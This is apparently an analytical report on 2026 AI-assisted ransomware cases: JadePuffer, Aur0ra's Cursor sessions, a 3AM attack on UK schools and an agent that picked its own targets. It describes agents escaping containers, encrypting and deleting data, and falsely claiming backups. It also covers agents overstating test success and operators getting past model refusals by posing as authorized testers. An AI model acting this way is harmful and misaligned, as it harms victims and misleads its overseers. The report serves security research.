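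After testing for a way out of the database, the agent cleaned up and wrote a small file marking the task as complete, which may mark a decision point. Clark interprets this as an agent "signaling readiness to proceed" to the ransomware phase, but he does not say who or what would receive the signal. The recipient could have been a person who had to approve the next step or a program coordinating several agents. There may also have been no recipient, since coding agents often leave such markers even when nothing will read them.

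### Faults in the extortion

The attack did serious damage but was badly designed for extortion. Its worst fault was that the agent encrypted the records with a random key, which the code displayed once as output but did not save or send anywhere. Clark therefore concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying.

The agent would have received the key as output, so the key may still have survived in a session log on the attacker's side. Clark does not discuss this. Even if such a log existed, the operator would have had to know the key was there and search for it.

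The payment address was also strange. It matches an example that appears throughout Bitcoin's developer documentation, and that a language model would therefore have met many times in training. But it is also a working address. Blockchain records show 737 transactions and about 46 bitcoin received over its history, and someone moved each deposit elsewhere immediately. Clark offers two explanations:

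- The model reproduced the address from its training data, and the wallet belongs to an unrelated person who collects whatever strangers send there.
- The operator gave the agent the address of a wallet that he or she really controlled, and it happens to be the one in the documentation.

Clark does not choose between the two explanations. The first seems much more likely, because nobody can take control of an existing Bitcoin address just by picking it. The second requires the operator to hold the keys to the wallet that the documentation uses as its example. A third possibility, which Clark does not mention, is that the operator's instructions may have contained the example as a placeholder that nobody replaced. Unless the operator controlled the wallet, a victim who paid would have sent the money to a stranger.

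The claim that the attacker had a copy of the data is also doubtful. Just before deleting the databases, the agent wrote in a comment that it had already backed up their contents to another server. Clark found no evidence of this, and the server's address appears only in that comment. In the July 20 follow-up, he wrote that there was no evidence of data theft in the first attack. But CyberScoop quotes him as saying that the operator had set up a staging server "used for the stolen data". He may have been describing the server's intended purpose.

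If there was no backup, the attacker had nothing to return, sell or publish, and the incident was ransomware without a usable key rather than data extortion. The model could have made up the backup, or planned one and treated it as done. An operator who trusted the comment would have believed the deletions were safe.

The ransom note was inaccurate as well. It described customer data and personal information as encrypted, but the code that Sysdig published encrypts only the configuration records, and the agent then deleted databases that apparently held customer data. The note also exaggerated the strength of the encryption, unless someone had changed MySQL's default settings. The version that Sysdig published gave no price or deadline, so a victim would have had to write to the email address to learn how much to pay. In the Claude Code campaign, by contrast, the notes named a sum based on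 the victim's finances.

The agent was very good at fixing errors, but it may not have fixed these faults because nothing alerted it to them. A failed login returns an error or an empty result, which the agent can respond to. Throwing away a key causes no error because the encryption works whether or not the key is saved. Writing the wrong payment address into a note causes no error either. The problem would come to light only when a victim tried to pay, probably after the agent had finished.

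A person who wanted the money could have caught both problems by reading the script and the note before the agent used them. Most likely, nobody did, or whoever did lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong. Scholes (2026) reports in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* that Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel also thinks the operator looks unskilled, and stresses that a person was still directing the model. Sysdig's evidence does not rule out that the operator was running a test or cared more about destruction than payment.

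Broken encryption alone does not prove that no person was involved. ZeroFox cites FunkSec, a group of inexperienced criminals who used AI to help write their ransomware and handled its keys so carelessly that the security company Avast could release a free decryption tool. Another ransomware program, Sicarii, reportedly had an encryption bug, introduced by AI, that made recovery impossible. People ran both operations but either failed to check the code or were unable to.

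*Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) similarly contrasts JadePuffer's effective hacking with its "half-baked" attempt to collect money. It compares JadePuffer with two earlier cases in which individuals used AI to break into organizations (nine Mexican government agencies in one case, at least 14 companies in the other) and then struggled to profit from the access. In these cases, at least, AI made breaking in much easier but did not provide a way to get paid.

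ZeroFox argues that established gangs like Qilin and Akira have good reason not to hand a whole operation to an agent prone to such faults, because they depend on victims believing that payment will produce a working decryption tool. A lone attacker with no reputation has less to lose. An unchecked agent can destroy a victim's data just as thoroughly when its operator has no chance of being paid.

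### The July 20 follow-up

Less than three weeks after the first report, Sysdig announced that the same attacker had returned to the same Langflow server with a new ransomware program, ENCFORGE (Clark, 2026, *JADEPUFFER evolves*). The program contained the email address from the first ransom note, which Clark considers the strongest link between the two attacks. Both attacks also came from the same internet address.

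In the first report, Clark listed the email address among details that the model might have invented, since it appeared in no database of known criminal contacts. Its reuse in a second program makes it more likely that a person supplied it, because an operator who builds in the same address again presumably expects to be able to read the replies. The model may still have made up the Bitcoin address.

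ENCFORGE targets about 180 types of file, including many used to store trained AI models and the data for training them. Clark estimates that replacing one such model could cost $75,000 to $500,000. The new program also avoids the main faults of the first attempt:

| | First attack | ENCFORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption key | Displayed once, with no copy saved or sent | Stored in a locked form that the holder of a private key can open |
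| Payment details | A Bitcoin address that matches a documentation example | Sent by email after the victim makes contact |
| Deadline | None in the published note | Seven days to make contact |
| Threat to publish data | None in the published note | None |

The program encrypts files with a random key, then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program. Only the matching private key can decrypt it. This is standard in professional ransomware, and it lets the attacker sell a working decryption key if they have kept the private key.

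ZeroFox takes the changes as evidence that the operator learned from the first attempt. That is plausible, since Sysdig had publicly described the faults, but it is not known who wrote ENCFORGE or when. ZeroFox dates the return to about three weeks after the first intrusion, roughly the gap between Sysdig's two reports. Clark mentions July 3, possibly as the date of the return, and writes that JadePuffer matured in "a matter of days". The operator may already have had the program in June, as ZeroFox allows, or may have bought it or built it quickly with AI. Nothing in the follow-up shows that an agent discovered its earlier ransom demand could not work.

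The agent again adapted quickly when the ransomware failed to download into the container, the sealed-off environment where Langflow was running. It wrote and revised a series of scripts to get out of the container and run the ransomware on the machine itself, and reached a final version in less than five and a half minutes.

It is less clear whether the ransomware ever ran. The final script was supposed to copy the program out of the container, but the agent had just confirmed that the program was not there. Sysdig's researchers later found it on the attacker's server under a slightly different name from the one the agent had requested. Clark does not explain how the agent could have copied a missing file, and he reports no count of encrypted files, although the script included a step to count them. If the Langflow server was a decoy, it may have held no valuable files.

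Clark found no evidence of data theft in the second attack and no leak site, so the threat again rested entirely on encryption. The new ransom note told victims to email an identification number and promised payment instructions and a key within 48 hours. Someone would then have to read the emails, set a price, check that the money had arrived and send the right key, which is more work than the first note left. Sysdig reports no such exchange with a victim and no payment in either attack.

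## The Aur0ra group's recorded instructions to its agents

Somebody in the ransomware group Aur0ra exposed a server to the internet that held conversations between an operator and a coding agent. The conversations show a person supplying access to victims' networks, setting the agent tasks, and redirecting it when a method failed or risked attracting attention. This record is fuller than those of GTG-2002 and JadePuffer. Anthropic published only simulated versions of GTG-2002's documents, and Sysdig never saw what JadePuffer's operator told the agent.

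Records like this are rare. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) points out that monitoring software on a victim's network often shows no sign that an attacker used AI. Researchers therefore usually depend on attackers leaving their own files where others can find them.

### The group and its exposed server

Aur0ra, also written Aurora, is a Russian-speaking group active since about April 2026. Sophos tracks it as GOLD OGRE. The group steals data, encrypts Windows machines and the servers that host virtual machines, and runs a leak site. The site had named 33 victims by the end of August, according to The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026). Like most large ransomware groups, Aur0ra works through affiliates. In one intrusion described by Black Hills Information Security, the attackers flooded employees with email, then phoned them posing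 as the IT help desk and used the call to gain remote access.

The security company CloudSEK (2026) identified the exposed folder, which anyone could browse without a password, as the home directory of the operator's own Linux machine. It contained results sorted by victim, stolen credentials, a command history, the group's encryption program and chat logs from Cursor, SpaceX's coding assistant. CloudSEK concluded with high confidence that the machine belonged to a Russian-speaking affiliate who carried intrusions through to extortion, rather than a broker selling access.

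Gambit Security, a company in Tel Aviv, also found the server and read 28 chat sessions on it. Reuters reviewed some of the logs, and Ynetnews published its report as *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack 7 companies*. Gambit and CloudSEK both published on August 27 and apparently worked from the same files, although The Hacker News calls their analyses independent.

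Sophos recovered its own set of Cursor material in late August, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*. It is unclear how much of this overlaps with the exposed folder. Gambit found the agent running only on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sophos found Cursor's Composer model and models from Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot, so it probably saw sessions that Gambit did not, perhaps later ones.

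The sources' dates don't quite match either. Reuters dates the chat logs from April 8 to May 21, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026) says Gambit's cases ended on May 26. CloudSEK, whose wider record of the operator's activity continues into July, places the use of Cursor in "the final weeks". Either CloudSEK also had records of later sessions, or it described the timing loosely.

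### What the victim counts measure

Reports on the case give at least nine different numbers, and some headlines treat them as rival estimates of the same thing. Most of them count different things:

| Number | Counted by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Gambit | Chat sessions with the agent |
| 10 | Gambit | Organizations against which the operator used the agent |
| 7 | Reuters | Companies that the hackers breached with some help from the agent (a minimum) |
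| More than 20 | CloudSEK | Organizations that the operator compromised between April and July, with or without AI |
| 17 | CloudSEK | Those among the 20 or more where the operator gained interactive access or control of the Windows domain |
| 4 | CloudSEK | The operator's victims that later appeared on the leak site |
| 3 | Sophos | Victims on the leak site in whose networks agents had gained control of the domain |
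| 8 | Gambit | Organizations in a second group of attacks, which Gambit links to Aur0ra with medium confidence |
| 33 | Ransomware.live, a tracking site | All victims on Aur0ra's leak site by the end of August |

The ten organizations in Gambit's analysis are probably among CloudSEK's 20 or more, since the two companies apparently used the same files and the periods overlap. The security company UVCyber describes Gambit's ten as "additional" targets, but adding the two figures would probably count many organizations twice. The reason Gambit has ten and Reuters seven is less clear, but some of the ten may be organizations where the logs show an attempt but no clear success.

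CloudSEK did not determine how many of the 20 or more victims the operator used AI to compromise, so the 17 cases of deep access cannot be attributed specifically to the agent. Reuters counted seven breaches and could not establish how much the agent had contributed to them either.

The leak-site figures do not reliably show how many victims faced a demand. Groups usually name a victim after it has refused to pay, so a victim missing from the site may have paid, still been negotiating, or never received a demand. Sophos' three victims may well be among CloudSEK's four. CloudSEK also read the record of one finished ransom negotiation and does not mention AI playing any part in it. In a separate case, Gambit found that AI guided the bargaining.

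### How the operator directed the agent

The operator started by giving the agent either a login or an existing connection to the victim's network. The agent made some of the connections itself, and it reported success after logging in to an Argentine company's VPN. Headlines about hackers using Cursor to "break in" are still a little misleading, because a person had supplied the access.

The group then gave the agents a target and an objective. According to Help Net Security, the agents mapped the network and its Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and permissions in a Windows network. They searched shared folders, documents and backups for passwords, then used them to move to other machines and gain higher privileges.

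Sophos obtained some of the operators' messages. Three of them show quite different kinds of direction:

- One presented a Windows network as the target and offered to set up a proxy connection and user accounts for the agent.
- Another asked the agent to find the victim's backup servers, network storage and virtualization systems.
- A third told it to stop guessing the passwords of domain administrators, who control the whole Windows network, and to try quieter methods.

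In the first message, the operator was doing support work for the agent. The second message looks like preparation for ransomware, because a victim that can restore its systems from backups has less reason to buy a decryption key. The agent could carry out the search without being told its purpose.

The third message is a correction that the agent might not have made by itself. Repeated password guessing fills a victim's logs with failed logins and can lock accounts. The agent can see that a login failed, but the output does not show whether the victim's security staff have noticed. JadePuffer's agent had a similar blind spot. Noise was also a problem in the intrusion Black Hills described, where each affected workstation opened roughly 10,000 connections to other machines.

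The operator's instructions varied widely in detail. Sometimes the operator gave only an objective, such as finding out what a particular user account was allowed to do or gaining access to any administrator account. Other times the operator named the tool to use or told the agent to follow an attack plan that it or another session had already generated. CloudSEK found one such plan, written in Russian, for exploiting the system that issues digital certificates in a Windows network.

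A detailed instruction therefore does not prove that a person worked out the details, because the operator may have been repeating the agent's own plan. UVCyber reports that the operator often just picked from next steps the agent had proposed. Conversely, a five-word message could reflect years of experience if it sent the agent to the right place.

This operator seems to have been experienced. CloudSEK found the same sequence of discovery steps across victims' networks, along with a private collection of custom tools. The target lists and scans also excluded every address and web domain belonging to Russia and its allies in the Commonwealth of Independent States. Otherwise the choice of victims looked opportunistic, much like that of human gangs.

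Anthropic concluded from its analysis of banned accounts that the ability to orchestrate AI, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. The Aur0ra case is a poor test of that claim because the operator apparently had both. A beginner might not have known that the password guessing was too noisy, or which of the agent's proposed steps was worth trying.

### Frequent failures and little human input

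Gambit found that most of the agent's commands did not achieve their purpose on the first attempt. The commands and scripts for each task were then changed several times. Some eventually worked, but in other cases the agent gave up and returned only a report of what it had tried.

Sophos found that agents moved through victims' networks with little input from the people directing them and, in some networks, gained control of the whole domain. People handled the initial break-in and the deployment of ransomware themselves.

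These findings mostly don't conflict, because Gambit described how often commands failed, while Sophos described how often people intervened. An agent may fail eight times, rewrite its script after each failure and succeed on the ninth attempt without any input from its operator. Reuters reports that the agent carried out hundreds of malicious operations over the 28 sessions, so the operator is unlikely to have planned each one in detail.

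The two accounts would conflict if a person had made most of the repairs. Gambit's statement, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, does not specify who changed the commands. Abdullahi (2026), in *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*, attributes the refinements to the hackers. The logs that Reuters read also look like a conversation, with the hacker issuing short commands and the agent replying with technical advice. But an agent that ends a task by reporting several failed attempts evidently made them before asking for help.

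Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, gave Reuters an informal estimate that the agent probably made the hackers 30 to 50 percent faster. If this is roughly right and refers to the operator's own working time, the operator was still doing much of the work, since leaving an agent alone in a network for hours would save far more time. But Sela may have meant the length of each intrusion, which might not fall much even if the agent worked unsupervised.

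Sophos and Gambit may also have examined different sessions. According to Sophos, the group at first used Anthropic's models almost exclusively and added others later, possibly as it moved from building tools to carrying out intrusions. If Sophos' material includes later work with other models, the agents in it may have needed less help than the one in Gambit's logs from April and May.

The agent most likely handled many small failures itself, and the operator stepped in when the agent had no other methods to try or chose a risky one. A count of the operator's messages, with a note of what each one changed, would show how much of the work the operator did. CloudSEK did not publish such a count, and the coverage of Gambit's and Sophos' findings does not include one.

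### Correcting an agent and approving its work

A person who corrects an agent supplies an ability it lacks, while a person who approves its work gives it permission. The two can look the same in a chat log, where the agent reports, the person replies and the work continues. If nobody replies, an agent that needs correction is stuck, and the intrusion fails unless the agent finds another method. An agent that needs only approval already has a workable next step and could take it immediately if the operator dropped the requirement.

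Correction can take up a lot of an operator's time without giving them much say over the crime. They might spend all day repairing failed logins and never decide whom to extort or how much to demand. Approving a step may take only seconds and still determine whether a victim is harmed. Correction should also become less necessary as models improve, whereas an operator can insist on approving a step however capable the agent becomes.

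The espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025 had clearer approval steps. Anthropic describes several points at which Claude returned to its human operator for review and further direction. Klein told CyberScoop that after listing a target's systems, Claude sent the list to a person instead of going straight on to the next step. Even in that campaign, the reviewers were partly correcting Claude's work, because its results were not always reliable.

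Most of the known interventions in the Aur0ra sessions look like corrections. The operator helped with tools and connections, and changed the approach when something did not work. The agent also refused a handful of requests that it judged harmful or illegal. The attackers presented the intrusions as authorized security testing, as GTG-2002 had done, and Sela said the hacker almost always got past the refusals. For the operator, overcoming a refusal is another kind of correction, although the agent's safeguards had initially worked as intended.

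Some failures may not have been the agent's fault. CloudSEK mentions one certificate attack that failed because of a network fault on the operator's side. A more capable model might have diagnosed the fault, but it could not have fixed it because it had no access to the machine.

The amount of correction the agent needed also depended on the model. Reuters describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as more basic than Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Gambit's failure rate is a poor guide to what a newer agent would achieve. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes financially motivated individuals who each sustained attacks on multiple victims, work that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

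The instruction to be quieter is harder to classify because the operator was both correcting a bad method and telling the agent how much risk to take. Even an excellent agent could not know the operator's risk tolerance without being told, but the operator could put it in an instruction file, as GTG-2002 apparently did, instead of repeating it in every session.

Checking the agent's results may be a more lasting job. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a laboratory where attackers used Cursor and several AI agents to develop tools and test them against security products. The agents built nearly 80 modules. They reported many failures at first and almost universal success after further rounds, but the recorded test output did not clearly support the later reports. An operator who believed them would have had no reason to correct anything. Sophos does not name Aur0ra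 in that account, although it later concluded with high confidence that GOLD OGRE had used AI for the same kind of testing.

Choosing from a list of next steps the agent proposes is closer to approval, because the operator can reject all of them. How much control this gave Aur0ra's operator depends on how often he or she rejected a suggestion, since someone who always accepts the first option is only nominally making the decisions.

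The clearest sign of human control is that people kept the deployment of ransomware for themselves. Even if an agent had full control of a victim's network, encryption would not begin until a person started it. An agent that could take over a Windows domain could presumably have run the encryption program that CloudSEK recovered, which takes a short list of settings, such as which folders to encrypt and how much of each file. JadePuffer's agent had encrypted its victim's records without any such program. Aur0ra's members may instead have kept the task because they worried that the model would refuse, or that it would start encrypting before they had finished copying the data. They may also just have been used to doing it themselves.

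## The 3AM attack on UK schools

In September 2026, a 3AM ransomware affiliate broke into a group of UK schools, stole financial files and encrypted 37 machines. Bitdefender investigated without chat logs, an instruction file or access to the attacker's computer. It concluded that a person had probably chosen the tasks while a language model did much of the detailed work. It based this largely on the commands that reached the schools' machines and the time between them. In the Aur0ra case, by contrast, Sophos had some of the operators' instructions to their agents, Help Net Security reported.

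Researchers consider 3AM a rebranding of the BlackSuit and Royal groups, with links to the disbanded Conti gang, according to Sophos' *A familiar playbook with a twist* (2025).

### Nine days in the schools' networks

Bitdefender could not determine how the attacker got in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of the company's findings, the first recorded activity was on September 10, when the attacker took stored credentials from the schools' backup systems. On September 12 and 13, the attacker used stolen administrator credentials to test connections to other machines. On September 14, the attacker collected more passwords and created two administrator accounts as back doors, using a different method for each. The attacker then copied about 40 financial files out of the network.

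The schools kept their user accounts in separate directories, called domains, so an account at one school did not normally work at another. On September 19, the attacker joined three of these domains in about three hours and gave one of the new accounts access to all of them. This put 50 machines within reach, and the attacker tried to remove the security software and then encrypted 37 of them.

The attacker used no new tools. Apart from the encryption program, most came with Windows, and a few were publicly available hacking tools. Martin Zugec, who contributed to the research, explained in Cybernews' *Interview with Martin Zugec, Bitdefender's Technical Solutions Director* that investigators have to judge commands in context, because the same command can come from an administrator doing their job or from an attacker preparing ransomware. Telling a human attacker from a model is harder still,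 because both may send the same command for the same purpose.

The length of the intrusion does not help establish whether AI was used. Sophos found that 3AM attackers in early 2025 also spent nine days in the network before trying to launch ransomware. They got in with a fake IT help-desk call, as Aur0ra's attackers did. Some AI-assisted attacks are far faster. Microsoft linked an AI attack platform to an intrusion at an internet provider in which the attacker planted back doors on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The 3AM attacker sometimes went longer than 13 minutes between two simple commands.

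### The timing argument

Bitdefender looked instead at the delays between individual commands. Its most detailed example comes from September 13, when the attacker tried several versions of one command in quick succession:

| What the attacker sent | Time since the previous command |
|---|---|
| Simpler commands, before the retries | 2 to 16 minutes |
| The same command again, unchanged | 41 seconds |
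| The command with one part changed | 49 seconds |
| A complete rewrite for an older Windows tool | 47 seconds |

Baciu reports that each of nine retries came after a delay of 40 to 101 seconds, regardless of how much the attacker had changed, while moving on to a new task took minutes.

The argument depends on how long it takes to write a command. A person can repeat a command almost instantly but needs more time to rewrite it for a different tool. A model can write either version in seconds, so most of the delay comes from running the command, returning the output and processing it. Those steps take about as long for a small change as for a large one. Baciu therefore attributes the short delays to a model handling retries, and the longer ones to a person reading the output and choosing what to do next.

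The unchanged command, which came after 41 seconds, provides a rough baseline because nobody had to write anything new. The version with one change took eight seconds longer, and the complete rewrite took only six seconds longer than the baseline. Six seconds is very little time for a person to compose a command for a different tool. But this calculation assumes that everything else took the same time on each attempt, and three delays are too few to establish that.

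Roey Eliyahu, head of the security company Salt Security, made a similar argument about JadePuffer. He told ITPro that a person whose first attempt fails will pause, reassess and consult others, whereas an agent corrects itself and retries in under a minute. The September 13 retries fit that description, although at least one of the nine took well over a minute. But many people also rerun a failed command without stopping to think.

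The evidence for a person is weaker than the evidence for a model, because it is mainly slowness and simple commands. The two groups of delays are also close together. The longest retry delay was 101 seconds, and the shortest of the earlier gaps was about two minutes. Typing errors would be better evidence of a person, since a model does not use a keyboard and would have no reason to make them. Sophos found some in the Aur0ra operators' logs, where keyboard slips had produced Cyrillic letters, according to Help Net Security.

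### Other signs of a model

Besides the timing, Bitdefender cited a command that tried to contact the schools' backup software with a port and login method that did not match the manufacturer's documentation. Baciu considers this typical of writing from memory instead of from the manual. Language models often produce plausible but incorrect technical details, though a person using an outdated guide could make the same mistake.

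The attacker also left confirmation files, self-labeling output and numbered revisions of the same script. Elastic Security Labs' *PHANTOMPULSE* describes similar traits in malware. It treats the numbered steps and unusually wordy status messages in a remote-control program as strong signs that the program's developer used an AI coding assistant.

Like the comments in JadePuffer's code, such signs are better evidence of who wrote the code than of who ran it. But if the attacker made the numbered revisions in the 3AM case during the intrusion, in response to failures, then a model was probably involved while the attack was under way, whether or not a person relayed its commands.

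### What Bitdefender calls interpretation

Baciu hedges parts of this account. He calls the attack "what we consider a hybrid operation" and writes that the split in the delays is "what it looks like" if a person picks tasks and a model retries them. He labels his conclusion that joining the schools' domains was the kind of work that suits a model "interpretation and not a finding".

His reasons are that the work is repetitive and that an attacker can usually fix a problem by reading the error and trying again. One wrong detail on either side stops the connection from working. After building the connections, the attacker ran a series of tests and restarted a related Windows service. But a competent Windows administrator would troubleshoot in much the same way, and might also finish in three hours. The domain work is therefore consistent with the hybrid explanation but adds little independent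 support for it.

Some press coverage dropped this caution. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the speed of the rewrite indicates that an AI agent wrote the commands, whereas Baciu wrote only that a person "would be expected to take noticeably longer". The magazine also wrote that the fix in the domain work comes from "a human reading the error". Baciu argued nearly the opposite, that reading errors and retrying suits a model. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, stayed closer to the original, writing that a person "appears" to have picked objectives while an agent interpreted the output and retried failed actions.

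Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's machine, so it could not document which model was involved or whether the model ran locally or on someone else's servers. It also could not tell whether a program connected the model to the schools' network or a person copied text back and forth.

Bitdefender nevertheless expects hybrid attacks to become more common in 2027, because they make economic sense for criminals. It says the attack needed no skill or money beyond what the attackers already had. If so, the model probably saved this affiliate time on work they could have done themselves, as it seems to have done for GTG-2002's operator. The forecast also has support beyond Bitdefender's reading of the 3AM case, since the Aur0ra logs record a person setting tasks for an agent several months earlier.

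### Other explanations for the delays

A script could produce some of the same pattern. Its author might have written it to run a command, repeat it after a failure, try a variation and finally switch to an older tool. The delays would not depend on the size of the change, because every version would already be written. Switching between standard Windows tools is also an obvious step to include. But a simple script would probably wait about the same time before each attempt, and the nine delays varied by a factor of two and a half. The strongest evidence against a script would be a series of changes that each addressed a specific error message, as in the JadePuffer attack.

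A fast human operator is also possible. A person could act within 47 seconds, especially by pasting alternative commands from a file, though JadePuffer's 31-second correction left a person less time. Criminals in these circles do prepare material in advance. According to Sophos, leaked chats from Black Basta, a gang with ties to 3AM, included a full script for its phone callers. The contrast between retries and new tasks is also consistent with a human operator, because people often work quickly while fixing one problem and slow down when deciding what to do next. A fast operator explains less well why a complete rewrite took no longer than a small change, unless the rewrite was already in the file.

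The pattern closely fits a person pasting text into a chatbot. They would copy the output, paste it into the chat, wait for an answer, then copy the new command and run it. Each round could easily take 40 to 101 seconds, and copying a rewritten command takes about as long as copying a slightly changed one. The timing doesn't make an automated connection more likely than manual pasting, which Bitdefender leaves open as a possibility.

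The difference matters for judging autonomy, even though the schools' machines would have received the same commands either way. With an automated connection, the person could leave while the model worked through its retries, whereas someone who pasted each command had a chance to read it and stop. If a person did paste the commands, the model's action share would also depend on what counts as performing a step. It could be high if writing the command counts, and close to zero if sending it does.

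A slow model might explain the long delays without a person. Planning a new task can require more processing than fixing a failed command, and a lengthy scan or a busy AI service may also have caused delays. But this does not explain why the slower commands were also simpler. The dated activity also falls on only five of the ten days from September 10 to 19, which suggests that someone came and went. That person may only have started the agent on each of those days.

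The attacker's connection to the network could also distort the delays. Attackers often control a machine through an implant, a hidden program that checks for new commands at intervals. SC Media's *‘TWINLOOT’ Python implant abuses Microsoft services for stealthy C2* describes an unrelated implant that checks every 15 seconds. If the 3AM attacker's tool checked less often than that, a command written in ten seconds and another written in thirty might both have waited until the next scheduled check. Small and large changes would then show the same delay even if a person had written them all. A fixed waiting time for failed connections would have a similar effect.

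A model handling the retries remains the most likely of these explanations, mainly because the timing, the incorrect backup command and the numbered scripts all support it. How the model was connected is much less certain. A person probably chose at least some of the tasks, but the long delays are only modest evidence of that.

Comparisons with known cases would make the method more reliable. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes attacks on educational institutions, reported by the security company Kaspersky, that had a manual phase and a faster agent phase. The article also covers a case in which another company, CrowdStrike, had transcripts that showed the operator stepping in at decision points. Delays from cases like these could show how often an experienced person works as fast as the 3AM attacker did.

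Companies already use rhythm to identify AI agents in other settings. Akamai's *Identifying Agentic Automation with Behavioral Telemetry* describes a model trained to distinguish agents from people by patterns in their mouse activity. A single mouse event reveals very little about who produced it, but Akamai found that even short sequences can be informative. Its model learned the difference from data, while Bitdefender's investigators had to judge nine retries by an unknown attacker.

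### What command timing cannot reveal

Even a perfect method for separating human from machine commands would not show who chose the schools, whether the affiliate bought access to them, or why a command arrived when it did. A five-minute delay might mean that the operator was deciding whether to go ahead, repairing a connection or away from the keyboard. An operator who had approved everything in advance through an instruction file would cause no delay.

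The attacker stole only about 40 financial files, which suggests that they were selected, perhaps to work out how much the schools could pay. The copying commands cannot show whether a person chose the files from a list or a model picked them by name. They also cannot show who read the files afterwards, because that would have happened on the attacker's machine.

Negotiation and payment also normally happen outside the victim's network, and the affiliate may have left them to 3AM's core team. An AI model may also have been involved in the bargaining, since IT Pro's *The biggest change in ransomware* reports that The Gentlemen use AI models in negotiations and data triage. Investigators would need the messages, and probably records from whoever wrote them, to find out who negotiated over the schools' files.

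## Campaigns in which the agent picked the targets

Choosing targets is the role researchers most often describe as still human, as Anthropic did in its September 2026 report and Clark did for JadePuffer. Two other 2026 campaigns put this in doubt. In one, an agent gave up on a software product and picked another to attack. In the other, an automated system turned newly released software patches into attacks on websites.

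Investigators found stolen data in both campaigns, but the published accounts mention no ransom demand, encryption or leak site, so neither is a known case of extortion. The campaigns are relevant because an extortionist could find victims in the same way.

### Four meanings of "choosing a target"

People use the phrase for at least four different decisions:

- Naming an organization: deciding to attack a particular company, school or agency. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, people did this.
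- Naming a sector or country: deciding what kind of organization to attack, or where. The Aur0ra operator did this in reverse by leaving Russia and its allies out of the scans.
- Choosing a software flaw: deciding which weakness to look for, which limits the possible victims to those who have it. Clop chose flaws in file-transfer software and learned afterwards whom it had robbed.
- Ranking victims already found: deciding which of the systems within reach deserve the most effort. GTG-2002's instruction file had a framework for prioritizing targets, although Anthropic called the campaign's targeting opportunistic.

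A person can make one of these decisions and leave the rest to the agent. An operator who tells an agent to attack French schools has chosen the country and sector, but if the agent chooses which flaw to exploit, it also determines which French schools are at risk.

In a mass attack, there may be nobody who names the target organizations. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who gave AI agents a prompt and a set of instructions and harvested thousands of other organizations' credentials in less than six hours. At that speed, the attacker probably did not consider each organization individually.

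### The agent that switched products

The first campaign was discovered because the agent mistakenly exposed the operator's entire home directory to the internet. It had started a file server there in response to a command sent through the messaging app Telegram. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found scripts, target lists and session logs in the directory and published its analysis on July 30, 2026. Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, told IT Brew that his team could read the operator's instructions to the models.

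Unit 42 describes the operator as a Chinese-speaking opportunist based in Zhuhai, China. They used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with Hermes Agent, an open-source program that let the model run commands and receive instructions over Telegram. The operator had written a procedure for the agent to follow when using a search engine that lists internet-connected systems.

One session, from May 7, shows how the agent chose what to attack:

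1. It started with Langflow, the AI-building tool that JadePuffer's agent would exploit the following month. It downloaded a public exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and found 84 Langflow systems online. The exploit worked only on systems with certain settings, and the vulnerable system it identified did not have them.
2. It noted that 84 was a small number and went looking for a flaw that affected more systems. It counted the exposed systems in 10 product families and searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for popular new exploits.
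3. It picked n8n, a tool for automating workflows. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10, and 258 GitHub users had starred the exploit. The search engine listed 647,017 n8n systems worldwide, 25,209 of them in China.
4. It sampled about 100 of the Chinese systems, probed roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. The exploit needed a web form that accepted file uploads without a login. One of the three systems had forms, but all of them required a login.
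5. It scanned more than 50 remaining Chinese systems and found no open form. The recovered log ends there.

The agent made a real and fairly sensible choice of target, but it made the same mistake twice. Its attack on Langflow had failed because of how owners had set up the software. It then chose n8n by severity, popularity and number of systems, none of which shows how many owners have left open the form that the exploit needs. Its notes suggest that it grasped the importance of an open form only after it had found vulnerable versions. It also took the GitHub stars as a sign that attackers were using the exploit widely, but a star is little more than a bookmark, and defenders leave them too.

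### What the operator compromised by hand

The agent did not break into anything in this session. The operator's confirmed successes came from separate attacks that Unit 42 calls manual. The operator took data from three organizations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a product that many companies use for remote access, and ran commands on 11 systems that used Marimo, a data analysis program. The operator also attacked nine web servers and three VPN gateways, without confirmed success. There may be more victims, because the operator deleted a list of other targets before the investigators saw the directory.

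The manual attacks may have been AI-assisted in Bitdefender's sense, with a person still choosing the flaws. The operator had given OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, full access to the folders where the exploits were developed, and Unit 42 found it notable that these folders matched the successful attacks. No Codex chat logs survived on the server. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules and that it had disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign.

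Some coverage of the case doesn't distinguish the agent's attacks from the operator's manual ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* opens by reporting that the attacker used language models to compromise systems in Asia, although every confirmed compromise came from the manual attacks. Several accounts also cite a figure of more than 460 attempted targets, which combines the agent's attempts with the operator's.

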